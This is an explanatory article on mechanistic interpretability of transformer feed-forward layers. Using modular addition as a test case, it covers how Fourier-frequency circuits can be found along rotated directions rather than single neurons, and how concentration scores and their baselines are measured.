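# Finding circuits in transformer feed-forward layers that do not line up with single neurons

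## Neurons, directions and the modular addition test

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and internal values. Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns text into a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately. The natural way to study a feed-forward layer is to note which inputs produce large values in each of its hidden units, called neurons. This works if every neuron has its own function. But if a layer spreads each part of an orderly computation over many neurons, examining them one at a time makes the computation look disordered.

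### The dense layer and the gated layer

The ordinary feed-forward layer, or dense layer, computes

W_down σ(W_up x)

where x is the incoming vector. The matrix W_up turns x into a longer hidden vector, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that vector separately, and the matrix W_down turns the result back into a vector of the original length. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. In the small transformers that Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained on modular addition, x has 128 entries and the hidden vector of the dense layer has 512.

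The gated layer, or GLU (gated linear unit), computes

W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden entry is therefore a product of two different weighted sums of the input, one of which has passed through σ. Leave σ out and the layer is bilinear, a product of two plain weighted sums.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put such layers into a transformer. Because they need three matrices instead of two, he cut the hidden vector to two-thirds of its length to keep the number of weights the same. Smithline and Mascioli likewise use 340 hidden entries instead of 512. After 524,288 training steps, the variant SwiGLU, whose σ is a smooth relative of ReLU, reached a log-perplexity (an error score on held-out text; lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the ReLU layer. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success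 to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the language-model families that later adopted SwiGLU, so a technique that can interpret only dense layers will be of limited use.

### Neurons, directions and rotations

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector, taken after σ in a dense layer and after the multiplication in a gated one. The neuron basis is the coordinate system with one axis per neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single variable.

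Take a layer with only two neurons, which has to keep track of two facts about a pair of numbers a and b. Let f be 1 if a is even and 0 if it is odd, and let g be the same for b. Suppose that training has produced

neuron 1 = 0.8 f + 0.6 g

neuron 2 = −0.6 f + 0.8 g

(Neuron 2 can go negative, which a gated layer allows and a ReLU layer does not.) The four possible cases then look like this:

| f | g | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
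|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 takes four different values, so someone watching it would probably conclude that it mixes several things together. Neuron 2 is just as hard to interpret. The two combinations in the last columns are exactly f and g. They are perpendicular directions of length 1, so they form a new pair of axes for the same plane, and switching to them is a rotation. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles and neither adds nor loses information. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats rotating the activations as equivalent to viewing them in another orthonormal basis, that is, along other perpendicular axes of unit length. The rest of the network can use f and g as easily as single neurons, because W_down only takes weighted sums.

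The example is easy because f and g were given. With 512 neurons and no list of features, an analyst has to find the axes from the data, and needs at least one case with a known answer to tell whether the search has worked. The search should find a circuit. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a sub-structure of a network responsible for some subtask. In a single feed-forward layer, a circuit consists of the directions the layer reads from its input, the way it combines them, and the directions it writes to its output, all for one task.

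### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The usual test for networks uses a modulus of 113. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and has to return the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. The network gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers c, and its output is the answer with the highest score.

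He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call modular addition a "canonical problem", and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call it a "standard testbed". There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so one can record a layer's hidden vector on every one of them. Attention alone cannot solve the task, as Smithline and Mascioli point out, so the feed-forward layer must do part of the computation.

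Modular addition is an attractive test mainly because researchers have already reverse-engineered a network trained on it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer of four heads and one dense ReLU layer of 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the final weights.

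### The Fourier transform on 113 points

The algorithm uses waves, which can be found with the discrete Fourier transform. The transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers, one for each n from 0 to 112, as a constant plus a sum of waves, where the wave at frequency k goes through k full cycles over the list. It gives the amount of one cosine and one sine for each k from 1 to 56. With the constant, that makes 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 amounts, so the list can be rebuilt exactly. Higher frequencies add nothing, since on whole numbers a cosine at frequency 113 − k has the same values as one at k. The power at frequency k is the sum of the squares of its cosine and sine amounts. A pure wave has all its power at one frequency, while a list with a single 1 among zeros has its power spread evenly over all of them.

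*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a lemma why waves suit this task. Shifting a list by b places, wrapping round at the end, changes each wave's phase (the point in the cycle at which it starts) but not its frequency. Adding b modulo 113 is such a shift, so a network that handles a few waves correctly doesn't need to store 12,769 separate sums.

### The algorithm, step by step

Write w for 2πk/113, the angle by which the wave at frequency k advances from one number to the next.

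The network first turns each number into points on circles. Its embedding, the matrix that assigns a vector to each token, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb), at a handful of key frequencies. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, these were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, each learned a different set of three or four frequencies. The form of the circuit is therefore known, but the analyst has to find out which frequencies a given network uses.

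Next, attention and the feed-forward layer between them form the cosine and sine of the summed angle, according to the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looks for these products because periodic activity alone does not amount to addition. Attention can produce some of them, because an attention head multiplies content by a weight. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each head's weight on a is approximately one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two of the four heads, the content is a wave at the same frequency, so multiplying it by the weight yields these products. The other two heads mostly amplify the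 waves.

The output step needs one more identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a fixed candidate c, the factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of two quantities already in the hidden vector, which a matrix can compute. Nanda and colleagues multiplied W_down by the matrix that produces the logits, which gives one map from 512 neurons to 113 scores. They found that this map depends almost entirely on ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. Removing these ten directions leaves a remainder with less than 0.55% of the map's size. When projected onto any one of the ten, the neuron activations closely follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explains between 93% and 98% of the variance. So the circuit, as the output uses it, consists of directions, even though most neurons in this dense layer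 also keep to a single frequency.

Finally, the network adds the scores from all the key frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the total is highest there. For other values of c, the cosines largely cancel.

With a = 70 and b = 60 the steps go as follows. At frequency 14 the number 70 sits at the point (−0.468, −0.884) on its circle and 60 at (−0.914, 0.405). The products give cos(w(a+b)) = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786 and sin(w(a+b)) = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619. That is the point where 17 sits at frequency 14. Four candidate answers then receive these cosines, if all five frequencies count equally:

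| candidate c | a + b − c, mod 113 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 112 (one short of a full turn) | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone can hardly separate 17 from 9 or from 1, because its wave repeats about every eight numbers. Frequency 35 separates 17 from 9 but not from 1, which takes frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues use the same differences of 8 and 16 to explain why networks need several frequencies; they print −0.56 for the last cosine in the table, which works out to −0.65.) *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likens the procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers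 a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the sets overlap in one place. The trained network's readings at frequencies 42 and 52 are about one and a half times as strong as those at the other three.

Nanda and colleagues' experiments deleting frequencies from the logits support the account. Performance fell to chance or below when they deleted the key frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

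### How far the answer is known

A dense layer contains no multiplication, so it is not obvious how it contributes products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but left the step between as a black box. They opened it in a simpler transformer whose attention is constant, so that the layer receives only the sum of the two points on the circle. The input to a neuron's ReLU is then proportional to

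cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. The ReLU clips this wave, and the neuron adds the result to the score of c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The doubling of the phase is an observation from the trained weights, and it holds almost exactly. A single clipped wave is a poor guide to a + b. Add up many neurons with evenly spread phases, though, and the sum approximates an integral whose value is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), times a factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| that is the same for every c.

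He and colleagues found the doubled phases again in two-layer networks, and describe the outcome as a majority vote in which the neurons' errors cancel. Relatedly, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with cosine weights and random phases return the correct sum with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Neither result requires any single neuron to represent cos(w(a+b)).

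The factor that depends on a − b distinguishes what Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, whose logits lack it. In a constant-attention network, with the circles isolated one at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. When a and b lie almost opposite each other on a circle, the factor is near zero, so that frequency provides almost no information about the sum and the network has to rely on others. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

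Researchers disagree about whether these are really two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined trained networks of both types, including ones that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same geometry in both just before the ReLU, the sum of two points on a circle. They argue that the Clock form is possible in theory but does not arise in these networks in practice. The two sides disagree about how the networks compute their logits, but both accept that each network uses a few key frequencies and builds its logits from cos(w(a+b−c)). Those shared findings are firm enough to test a method against. A method that is applied to the hidden vector and fails to find waves in a + b at those frequencies has missed the circuit. A claim about the exact formula inside each neuron would be harder to grade.

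### The task

An analyst studying an unfamiliar feed-forward layer first considers whether its design gives single neurons any reason to carry separate features. This matters because Smithline and Mascioli report that gated layers learn modular addition as well as dense ones do but show far less of the frequency structure in single neurons. The analyst then measures how much of each neuron's activity sits at one frequency, rotates the hidden vector to new axes, and takes the same measure along those axes for comparison. Even if activity along the new axes is more concentrated at one frequency, the analyst still has to remove those directions and test whether the network can add without them, because the measurement alone doesn't show that the network uses them.

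## When neurons can be expected to carry separate features

Looking at single neurons is the easiest way to study a feed-forward layer. In the modular addition network, an analyst can plot each neuron's activation over all input pairs without first choosing directions in activation space. The plots will be informative only if training tends to align features with neurons, and there is a general argument that it should.

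### Why the neuron axes are special

A feed-forward layer without a nonlinearity would compute W_down W_up x. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ the matrix that undoes it. If we replace W_up with R W_up and W_down with W_down Rᵀ, the hidden coordinates change, but the two rotations cancel and the output stays the same for every x. The training loss therefore stays the same, and so does the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the basis of such a layer non-privileged. A feature can lie in any direction, and there is no reason to expect features to line up with the coordinate axes.

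With σ restored, the rotated layer computes W_down Rᵀ σ(R W_up x), and the rotations no longer cancel because σ stands between them. The rotation from the two-neuron example, whose new axes were (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), shows this when σ is ReLU. Without the rotation, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.4, −0.2), which ReLU turns into (1.4, 0), and rotating back gives (1.12, −0.84) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because σ acts on each coordinate separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) starts from this property when it examines whether analysing features along neuron axes is legitimate.

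According to *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), most elementwise nonlinearities σ preserve only those changes of coordinates that reorder neurons or rescale them individually (by positive factors, in the case of ReLU). Neither operation mixes neurons, so the neuron basis is privileged, meaning that the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions.

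This restricts how the layer can compute its hidden vector, but an analyst can still describe that vector using any axes after σ is applied, as in the two-neuron example.

The last step goes from special axes to features on those axes. A ReLU neuron clips one weighted sum. If the sum contains two unrelated features, the clipping depends on both, and the result contains terms in which they are entangled. Squaring makes these terms easy to see:

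(u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v²

If u is a wave at frequency 14 and v a wave at frequency 35, the term 2uv helps with neither frequency, and other neurons have to cancel it. A neuron that receives only u produces no such term. The square is a reasonable substitute for ReLU here. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square or an absolute value, the network still got every sum right. With a cube, or with no nonlinearity at all, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance with 23 possible answers.

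This last step is the weak one because it is a claim about where training will end up, while the earlier steps are algebra. Even if there is a reason for alignment, other pressures can outweigh it. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes an "incentive" and warns that features in a privileged basis often fail to align with it. The incentive has some experimental support. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), new activation functions privileged a different set of axes from the usual one, and after training the activations clustered only around the new axes. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, but it doesn't establish that each axis carries one feature, since activations can cluster around an axis for several unrelated reasons.

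### Single-frequency neurons in dense layers

Dense layers trained on modular addition are a very favourable case. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a quadratic expression in cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), using one key frequency at a time. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The outgoing weights show the same pattern. For example, 44 neurons follow frequency 14, and their combined map to the logits contains almost only the sine and cosine at that frequency.

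The fits also capture nearly everything that matters for the task. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 neurons with the fitted expressions and left the other 79 unchanged, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. They concluded that the computation is "mostly aligned with the neuron basis".

Yip and colleagues found an even cleaner pattern in their constant-attention transformer, which adds modulo 59. For most neurons, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance of the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and one frequency, almost always the same one, explains over 98% of the variance of the outgoing weights. They report that their results carry over to another 150 transformers.

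These figures are not directly comparable with those of Nanda and colleagues, because Yip and colleagues measured the activity before the ReLU. The ReLU clips a wave, which adds other frequencies to it. After a pure cosine passes through a ReLU, about 84% of its variance is at the original frequency and about 15% is at twice that frequency. An analyst who measures after the ReLU and counts only one frequency should therefore not expect 96%, even from a neuron whose input is a pure cosine.

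Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In a two-layer ReLU network that adds modulo 23, He and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons had settled on a single frequency, and that together they covered all 11 available frequencies. Their explanation is that a neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with an input phase φ and an output phase ψ. A frequency's growth rate depends on its current strength and on cos(2φ − ψ), so it grows fastest when ψ = 2φ. Training also moves the phases towards that relation. A frequency that starts out strong and nearly aligned therefore grows faster and faster, until it is much stronger than the others in that neuron.

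If the starting weights are small, the neurons barely influence one another during this stage, and each ends up with its own dominant frequency. When the researchers held back part of the data, so that the network grokked, weight decay then removed what remained of the other frequencies. This goes further than the privileged-basis argument by describing how a neuron comes to specialise. But the theory mainly covers squared activations and small starting weights, so for a ReLU transformer it is plausible but unproven.

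*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* extends the finding to plain feed-forward networks and to transformers with constant or learned attention. In networks with one hidden layer, a single sine wave fits the input to the great majority of neurons. But some neurons in narrow layers also have a weaker second frequency, which becomes rarer as the layer gets wider. In deeper transformers, neurons after the first layer can carry separate waves in a and b, waves in their sum, or a mixture of these. Expecting one frequency per neuron is therefore safest in the first feed-forward layer of a reasonably wide network.

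The number of neurons that take part can change without changing the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. With ordinary training, the outgoing weights were as concentrated as if about 154 neurons had equal weight and the rest had none. When the researchers gave every neuron's gradient (the signal that adjusts its weights) the same size, that number rose to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same Fourier algorithm, although test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

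A circuit can thus occupy almost the whole layer without any neuron mixing frequencies. The more evenly distributed networks were also damaged less when the researchers deleted neurons at random. If deleting one neuron does no damage, an analyst can conclude that the layer is redundant, but not whether its features line up with single neurons.

Even in the best of these layers, it takes a group of neurons to supply cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), so a single neuron is not a complete feature. Inspecting neurons one at a time is still useful because it reveals which frequencies the network uses and which neurons belong to each.

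### Three reasons why neurons may look disordered

In the mildest case, a layer has no more features than neurons and stores them along perpendicular directions that differ from the neuron axes, as in the two-neuron example.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them, so it can find such a rotation if the features differ in variance. In the example, f and g are each 1 about half the time, independently of each other, so the data vary equally in every direction of the plane and PCA can't identify the rotation.

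A harder case is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular. Take two neurons and three features, stored along

v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

which point 120 degrees apart. Suppose that only the first feature is active, so the hidden vector is v₁. Multiplying it entry by entry with each direction and adding up gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU in a later layer can remove the negative readings, and the right feature remains. With v₁ and v₂ both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the active features come through at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features are rarely active together.

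No rotation can separate these three features, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes. If the features are equally common, the variance is again the same in all directions, and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions. More generally, PCA never returns more components than there are neurons, so it can't find all the features of a layer in superposition. That requires a method that can return more directions than there are neurons.

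A network trained on modular addition has little need for superposition, because the circuit that Nanda and colleagues described requires only ten directions and the layer has 512 neurons. The task is therefore a good test of whether a method can undo a rotation, but success on it is no evidence that the method can handle superposition.

The remaining possibility is that one feature needs more than one axis. The position of a number on a circle is an example: the cosine alone doesn't determine it, since two points on the circle share each cosine (except at the extremes), so it takes a plane to represent one angle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied this by collecting all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and treating them as a group. If a neuron applies the same phase φ to both inputs, the sum that enters its ReLU is, up to scale,

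cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets on the right do not depend on the neuron, so every neuron in the group is a weighted sum of the same two quantities. The group's activations therefore lie in a plane, however many neurons it has. In trained networks with either constant or learned attention, the first two principal components of such a group explained more than 99% of the variance. A feed-forward network that received a and b side by side, rather than added together, used different phases for the two inputs. In its groups, four principal components each explained about a quarter of the variance.

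PCA does well here at finding the plane, or the four-dimensional space, but it can't give one axis per feature because no such axes exist. When several components have equal variance, their orientation within the space is also arbitrary. Plotting the first of these components alone shows a wave with an arbitrary phase, while plotting the first two together shows the disc filled by sums of two points on a circle.

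These conditions can occur together. A layer might represent each frequency in a plane, with the planes oriented so that every neuron's activation depends on several of them. PCA could then recover the planes if their variances differ enough, but the analyst would still have to interpret the components in pairs.

### What gating changes

In a gated layer the hidden vector is an elementwise product, which depends on the choice of axes, as ReLU does. Take u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), whose product is (1, −1). The same rotation as before turns them into (0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, −0.2), whose product is (0.28, −0.28), but rotating the original product gives (1.4, −0.2). Even a bilinear layer, which has no σ, depends on the axes in this way. The neuron basis of a gated layer is therefore privileged, and the general argument still applies.

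The incentive to keep features apart is weaker, however. Suppose an output requires x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Two bilinear neurons can supply one product each, but it is also true that

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

so two neurons that each mix all four quantities can do the same job. With a factor of 1/√2 in each of the incoming weights, the sum of the squared weights is also the same, and weight decay favours neither arrangement. ReLU neurons have much less freedom of this kind, because each one puts a crease in the layer's output at the place where its own weighted sum crosses zero. To reproduce ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with two other neurons, those neurons would need their creases in the same places.

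The exchange leaves no unwanted cross terms only when both products contribute to the same output, as the two products that make up cos(w(a+b)) do. It therefore allows gated neurons to mix the terms of one frequency. Exchanging terms between frequencies would leave cross terms, because different frequencies contribute to the logits in different patterns. The identity also doesn't hold exactly in a layer with a smooth σ in the gate.

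A gated neuron also differs in having two weighted sums, which need not follow the same frequency. If one factor is a wave in *a* at frequency 14 and the other is a wave in *a* at frequency 35, their product has its power at frequencies 21 and 49. So even when each sum follows a single frequency, the neuron's output can resemble neither sum. The proof by He and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers squared neurons, whose two factors are identical.

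Theory therefore gives less reason to expect single-frequency neurons in a gated layer than in a dense one, but it does not rule them out. Smithline and Mascioli measured an average Fourier concentration of 0.17 per neuron in gated layers and 0.34 in dense layers.

### Comparing neurons with random axes

An analyst can also test for alignment directly by checking whether neurons score higher than randomly chosen axes on a measure of how orderly the activity along an axis is, such as the share of its variance at one frequency. The analyst scores every neuron, then draws a random rotation, scores each of the new axes, and repeats this for many rotations. To draw a rotation for 512 neurons, the analyst can fill a 512 × 512 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then adjust its columns to be perpendicular and of length 1.

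The random axes are necessary because the score they achieve is hard to guess. Suppose that a layer uses five equally strong frequencies, each in a plane of its own, with the planes perpendicular to one another. One might expect a random axis to have about 20% of its variance at its strongest frequency. In fact a random axis picks up the five frequencies unevenly, and the strongest accounts on average for

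(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 46%

In this layer, a neuron with 46% of its variance at one frequency would be no more specialised than an arbitrary mixture. Yip and colleagues report 96% for most of their neurons, which is well above such a baseline.

If neurons clearly outscore random axes, the layer's structure lines up with them at least in part, and inspecting neurons is worthwhile. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is better than comparing only the averages, because a layer can contain many specialised neurons and a minority of mixed ones, as the network of Nanda and colleagues did. Neurons can also beat random axes easily and still be worse than axes fitted to the data. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04), so random axes almost never come close to the best ones.

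In a related experiment, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied random rotations to hidden layers of convolutional image classifiers and then retrained the networks. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the layers up to that point had kept random, untrained weights. Such networks clearly depend on the directions of single neurons. But the same paper found that networks trained from different random starting weights did not develop matching sets of neurons, so this dependence is not evidence that training aligns one natural set of features with single neurons. A layer whose neurons each respond to several unrelated features could react to a rotation in the same way.

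If neurons score no better than random axes, inspecting them one by one is unlikely to reveal a circuit. A circuit may still exist, because the same result can come from features on rotated axes, from superposition, or from a layer with no order of the kind being scored. Random rotations can't be used to distinguish these cases, since they would miss a good set of axes even if one existed.

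## Measuring how much of a signal sits at one frequency

Researchers studying modular addition usually compare neurons with other axes by Fourier concentration, the share of a signal's spectral power at its strongest frequency. Smithline and Mascioli compute it the same way for single neurons and principal components. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on several choices that papers do not always state.

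### The procedure

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the signal h(a, b), which is either one neuron's activation or a weighted sum of activations.
2. For each s from 0 to 112, average h over the 113 pairs whose sum is s modulo 113. For s = 17 these are (0, 17), (1, 16) and so on to (17, 0), followed by (18, 112), (19, 111) and the rest. The result is a list of 113 numbers, the signal's profile.
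3. Subtract the profile's mean and take its Fourier transform, which gives a power P(k) for each frequency k from 1 to 56.
4. Divide the largest power by the total:

C = max P(k) / (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(56))

C is also the share of the profile's variance that the best-fitting single wave explains. A pure wave scores 1, whatever its frequency, phase or size.

Subtracting the mean matters for ReLU neurons because their outputs are never negative and so have a large constant part. If that constant were left in the total, a perfectly regular ReLU neuron could score as low as 0.18.

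### What the averaging discards

Averaging over pairs with the same sum keeps only the part of a signal that depends on a + b. Take the product that appears in the addition formula:

cos(wa) cos(wb) = ½ cos(w(a+b)) + ½ cos(w(a−b))

Among the pairs with a given sum, the difference a − b takes every value from 0 to 112 once, so the second term averages to zero. This leaves half of cos(w(a+b)), a pure wave with a score of 1. The sum cos(wa) + cos(wb) averages to zero because a and b each run through all their values. A product of waves at two different frequencies, one in a and one in b, also vanishes, as does the product of two waves in a alone that a gated neuron can form.

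This is a sensible filter for a circuit that adds, since merely periodic neurons don't pass it. But it can remove most of a neuron's activity. The idealised neuron that Yip and colleagues studied receives

x = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

and they split its ReLU into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is a wave in a plus a wave in b, so it averages to zero. In the second, averaging replaces |cos(w(a−b)/2)| with its mean, 2/π, and the profile is

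(2/π) |cos(ws/2 + φ)|

About 95% of this profile's power is at frequency k, so the neuron scores 0.95. But the profile contains only about 11% of the neuron's variance. Roughly 74% is in the separate waves in a and b, and most of the rest depends on a − b.

Reporting how much of the variance remains after averaging is therefore useful. If almost none remains, C describes only that small remainder and can take nearly any value. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each neuron over all pairs without averaging first, so their figure of 85% for most neurons is not a Fourier concentration and shouldn't be compared directly with one.

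Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, computes a different measure from the same averaged profiles. The paper lists three possible reasons for a low reading: the network formed no structure, the analyst used the wrong basis, or the averaging cancelled the structure.

### The ceiling

A standard Fourier routine applied to 113 numbers returns 113 coefficients, rather than one power for each of the 56 frequencies. For a real-valued signal, the coefficients at k and 113 − k have the same power, so a pure wave at frequency 14 appears at both 14 and 99, with half its power at each. If the analyst divides the largest power by the sum of them all, even a pure wave scores only 0.5. Adding the two powers in each pair before dividing makes the maximum score 1.

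Smithline and Mascioli do not state which convention they use, but the ceiling appears to be 0.5, judging from their results. Their highest average for neurons is 0.48, in mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token to one of several small feed-forward networks), and it varied by only 0.01 between training runs. The leading principal components of their gated layers average 0.49. If the ceiling were 1, it would be a strange coincidence for such different signals to both average just under 0.5. In one comparison, gated neurons average 0.07, which is less than random noise would score if each frequency were counted once. This is an inference from published values, and checking the released code could confirm or refute it.

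If that is right, the previous section's averages of 0.34 for dense neurons and 0.17 for gated neurons become 0.68 and 0.34 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The scores below use that scale unless stated otherwise.

### The noise level

White noise has the same expected power at every frequency, but in any one sample some frequencies come out stronger than others. The strongest of 56 has an expected share of

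(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/56) / 56 ≈ 0.082

or 0.041 if both halves count separately. (The same formula with five terms gave the 46% for random axes in a layer with five frequencies.) About one noise signal in twenty scores above 0.12, and the highest score among 512 of them is typically about 0.18. A single neuron at 0.15, picked out because it looked promising, is therefore no evidence of structure. An average of 0.15 over a whole layer could not plausibly come from white noise.

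However, an untrained network could also produce it. Suppose a neuron multiplies a random function of a by a random function of b. Averaging this product over pairs (a, b) with the same sum convolves the two functions, so the result's power at each frequency is proportional to the product of their powers there. Products of random numbers are more uneven than the numbers themselves, so one frequency stands out more and the expected score rises to about 0.16. This matters especially for gated layers, whose neurons compute products by design.

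Sivasankar suggests, but did not test, that the same mechanism explains why untrained networks scored far above noise in the 2026 experiments. On a task of composing permutations of five objects, the 95th percentile of the measure was 0.40 for untrained networks and 0.08 for noise. These figures don't apply to Fourier concentration, which is a different measure, but the recommendation to take the baseline from untrained networks still holds. The untrained networks need the same architecture as the trained one, because gated and dense layers may score differently before training.

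### Harmonics

A neuron's input weights can be perfectly periodic and still score below 1. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer to add modulo 97. In most neurons, the input weights followed square waves instead of cosines. The weights stayed close to one of two values, with intermediate values only where the sign changed.

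The Fourier transform splits a square wave into a wave at the basic frequency and harmonics at three, five, seven times that frequency and so on. For a square wave that alternates between −1 and 1, the best-fitting cosine has an amplitude of 4/π and therefore a mean square of

(4/π)² / 2 = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

against 1 for the square wave itself. A perfect square wave thus scores about 0.81, or 0.41 where the ceiling is 0.5.

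Harmonics can also land on frequencies that the network uses for something else. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 14 and its third harmonic, 42, were both key frequencies. A neuron with power at both might carry two features or one square wave. The ratio of the two powers helps distinguish these cases, because the third harmonic of a square wave has one ninth of the power at the basic frequency.

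Averaging over pairs weakens harmonics considerably. A ReLU neuron that adds two square waves of equal size, one in a and one in b, is active only when both are positive. Its profile is a triangle wave with 98.6% of its power at the basic frequency. With cosine inputs, as in the example from Yip and colleagues, that share was 95%. For neurons like these, harmonics can explain a score of 0.95 but not one of 0.5.

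Some additional peaks serve a function and are not just by-products of a wave's shape. Yip and colleagues found that their constant-attention network also uses secondary frequencies at exactly twice its key frequencies. These compensate for the pairs (a, b) where the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| makes the key frequency nearly useless. Filtering out the doubled frequencies to get cleaner scores would remove a working part of the algorithm.

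### Spread over neurons or spread over frequencies

A low average score has two very different explanations. The layer may use a few frequencies that are mixed together in every neuron, or it may have no preferred frequencies at all. The summed spectrum separates these cases. It is the power at each frequency added over all neurons:

S(k) = P₁(k) + P₂(k) + … + P₅₁₂(k)

Rotating the hidden vector does not change S(k). At each frequency k, the cosine amounts of the 512 neurons form one vector and their sine amounts form another, and S(k) is the sum of the squared lengths of these two vectors. The rotation applies to both vectors and preserves their lengths.

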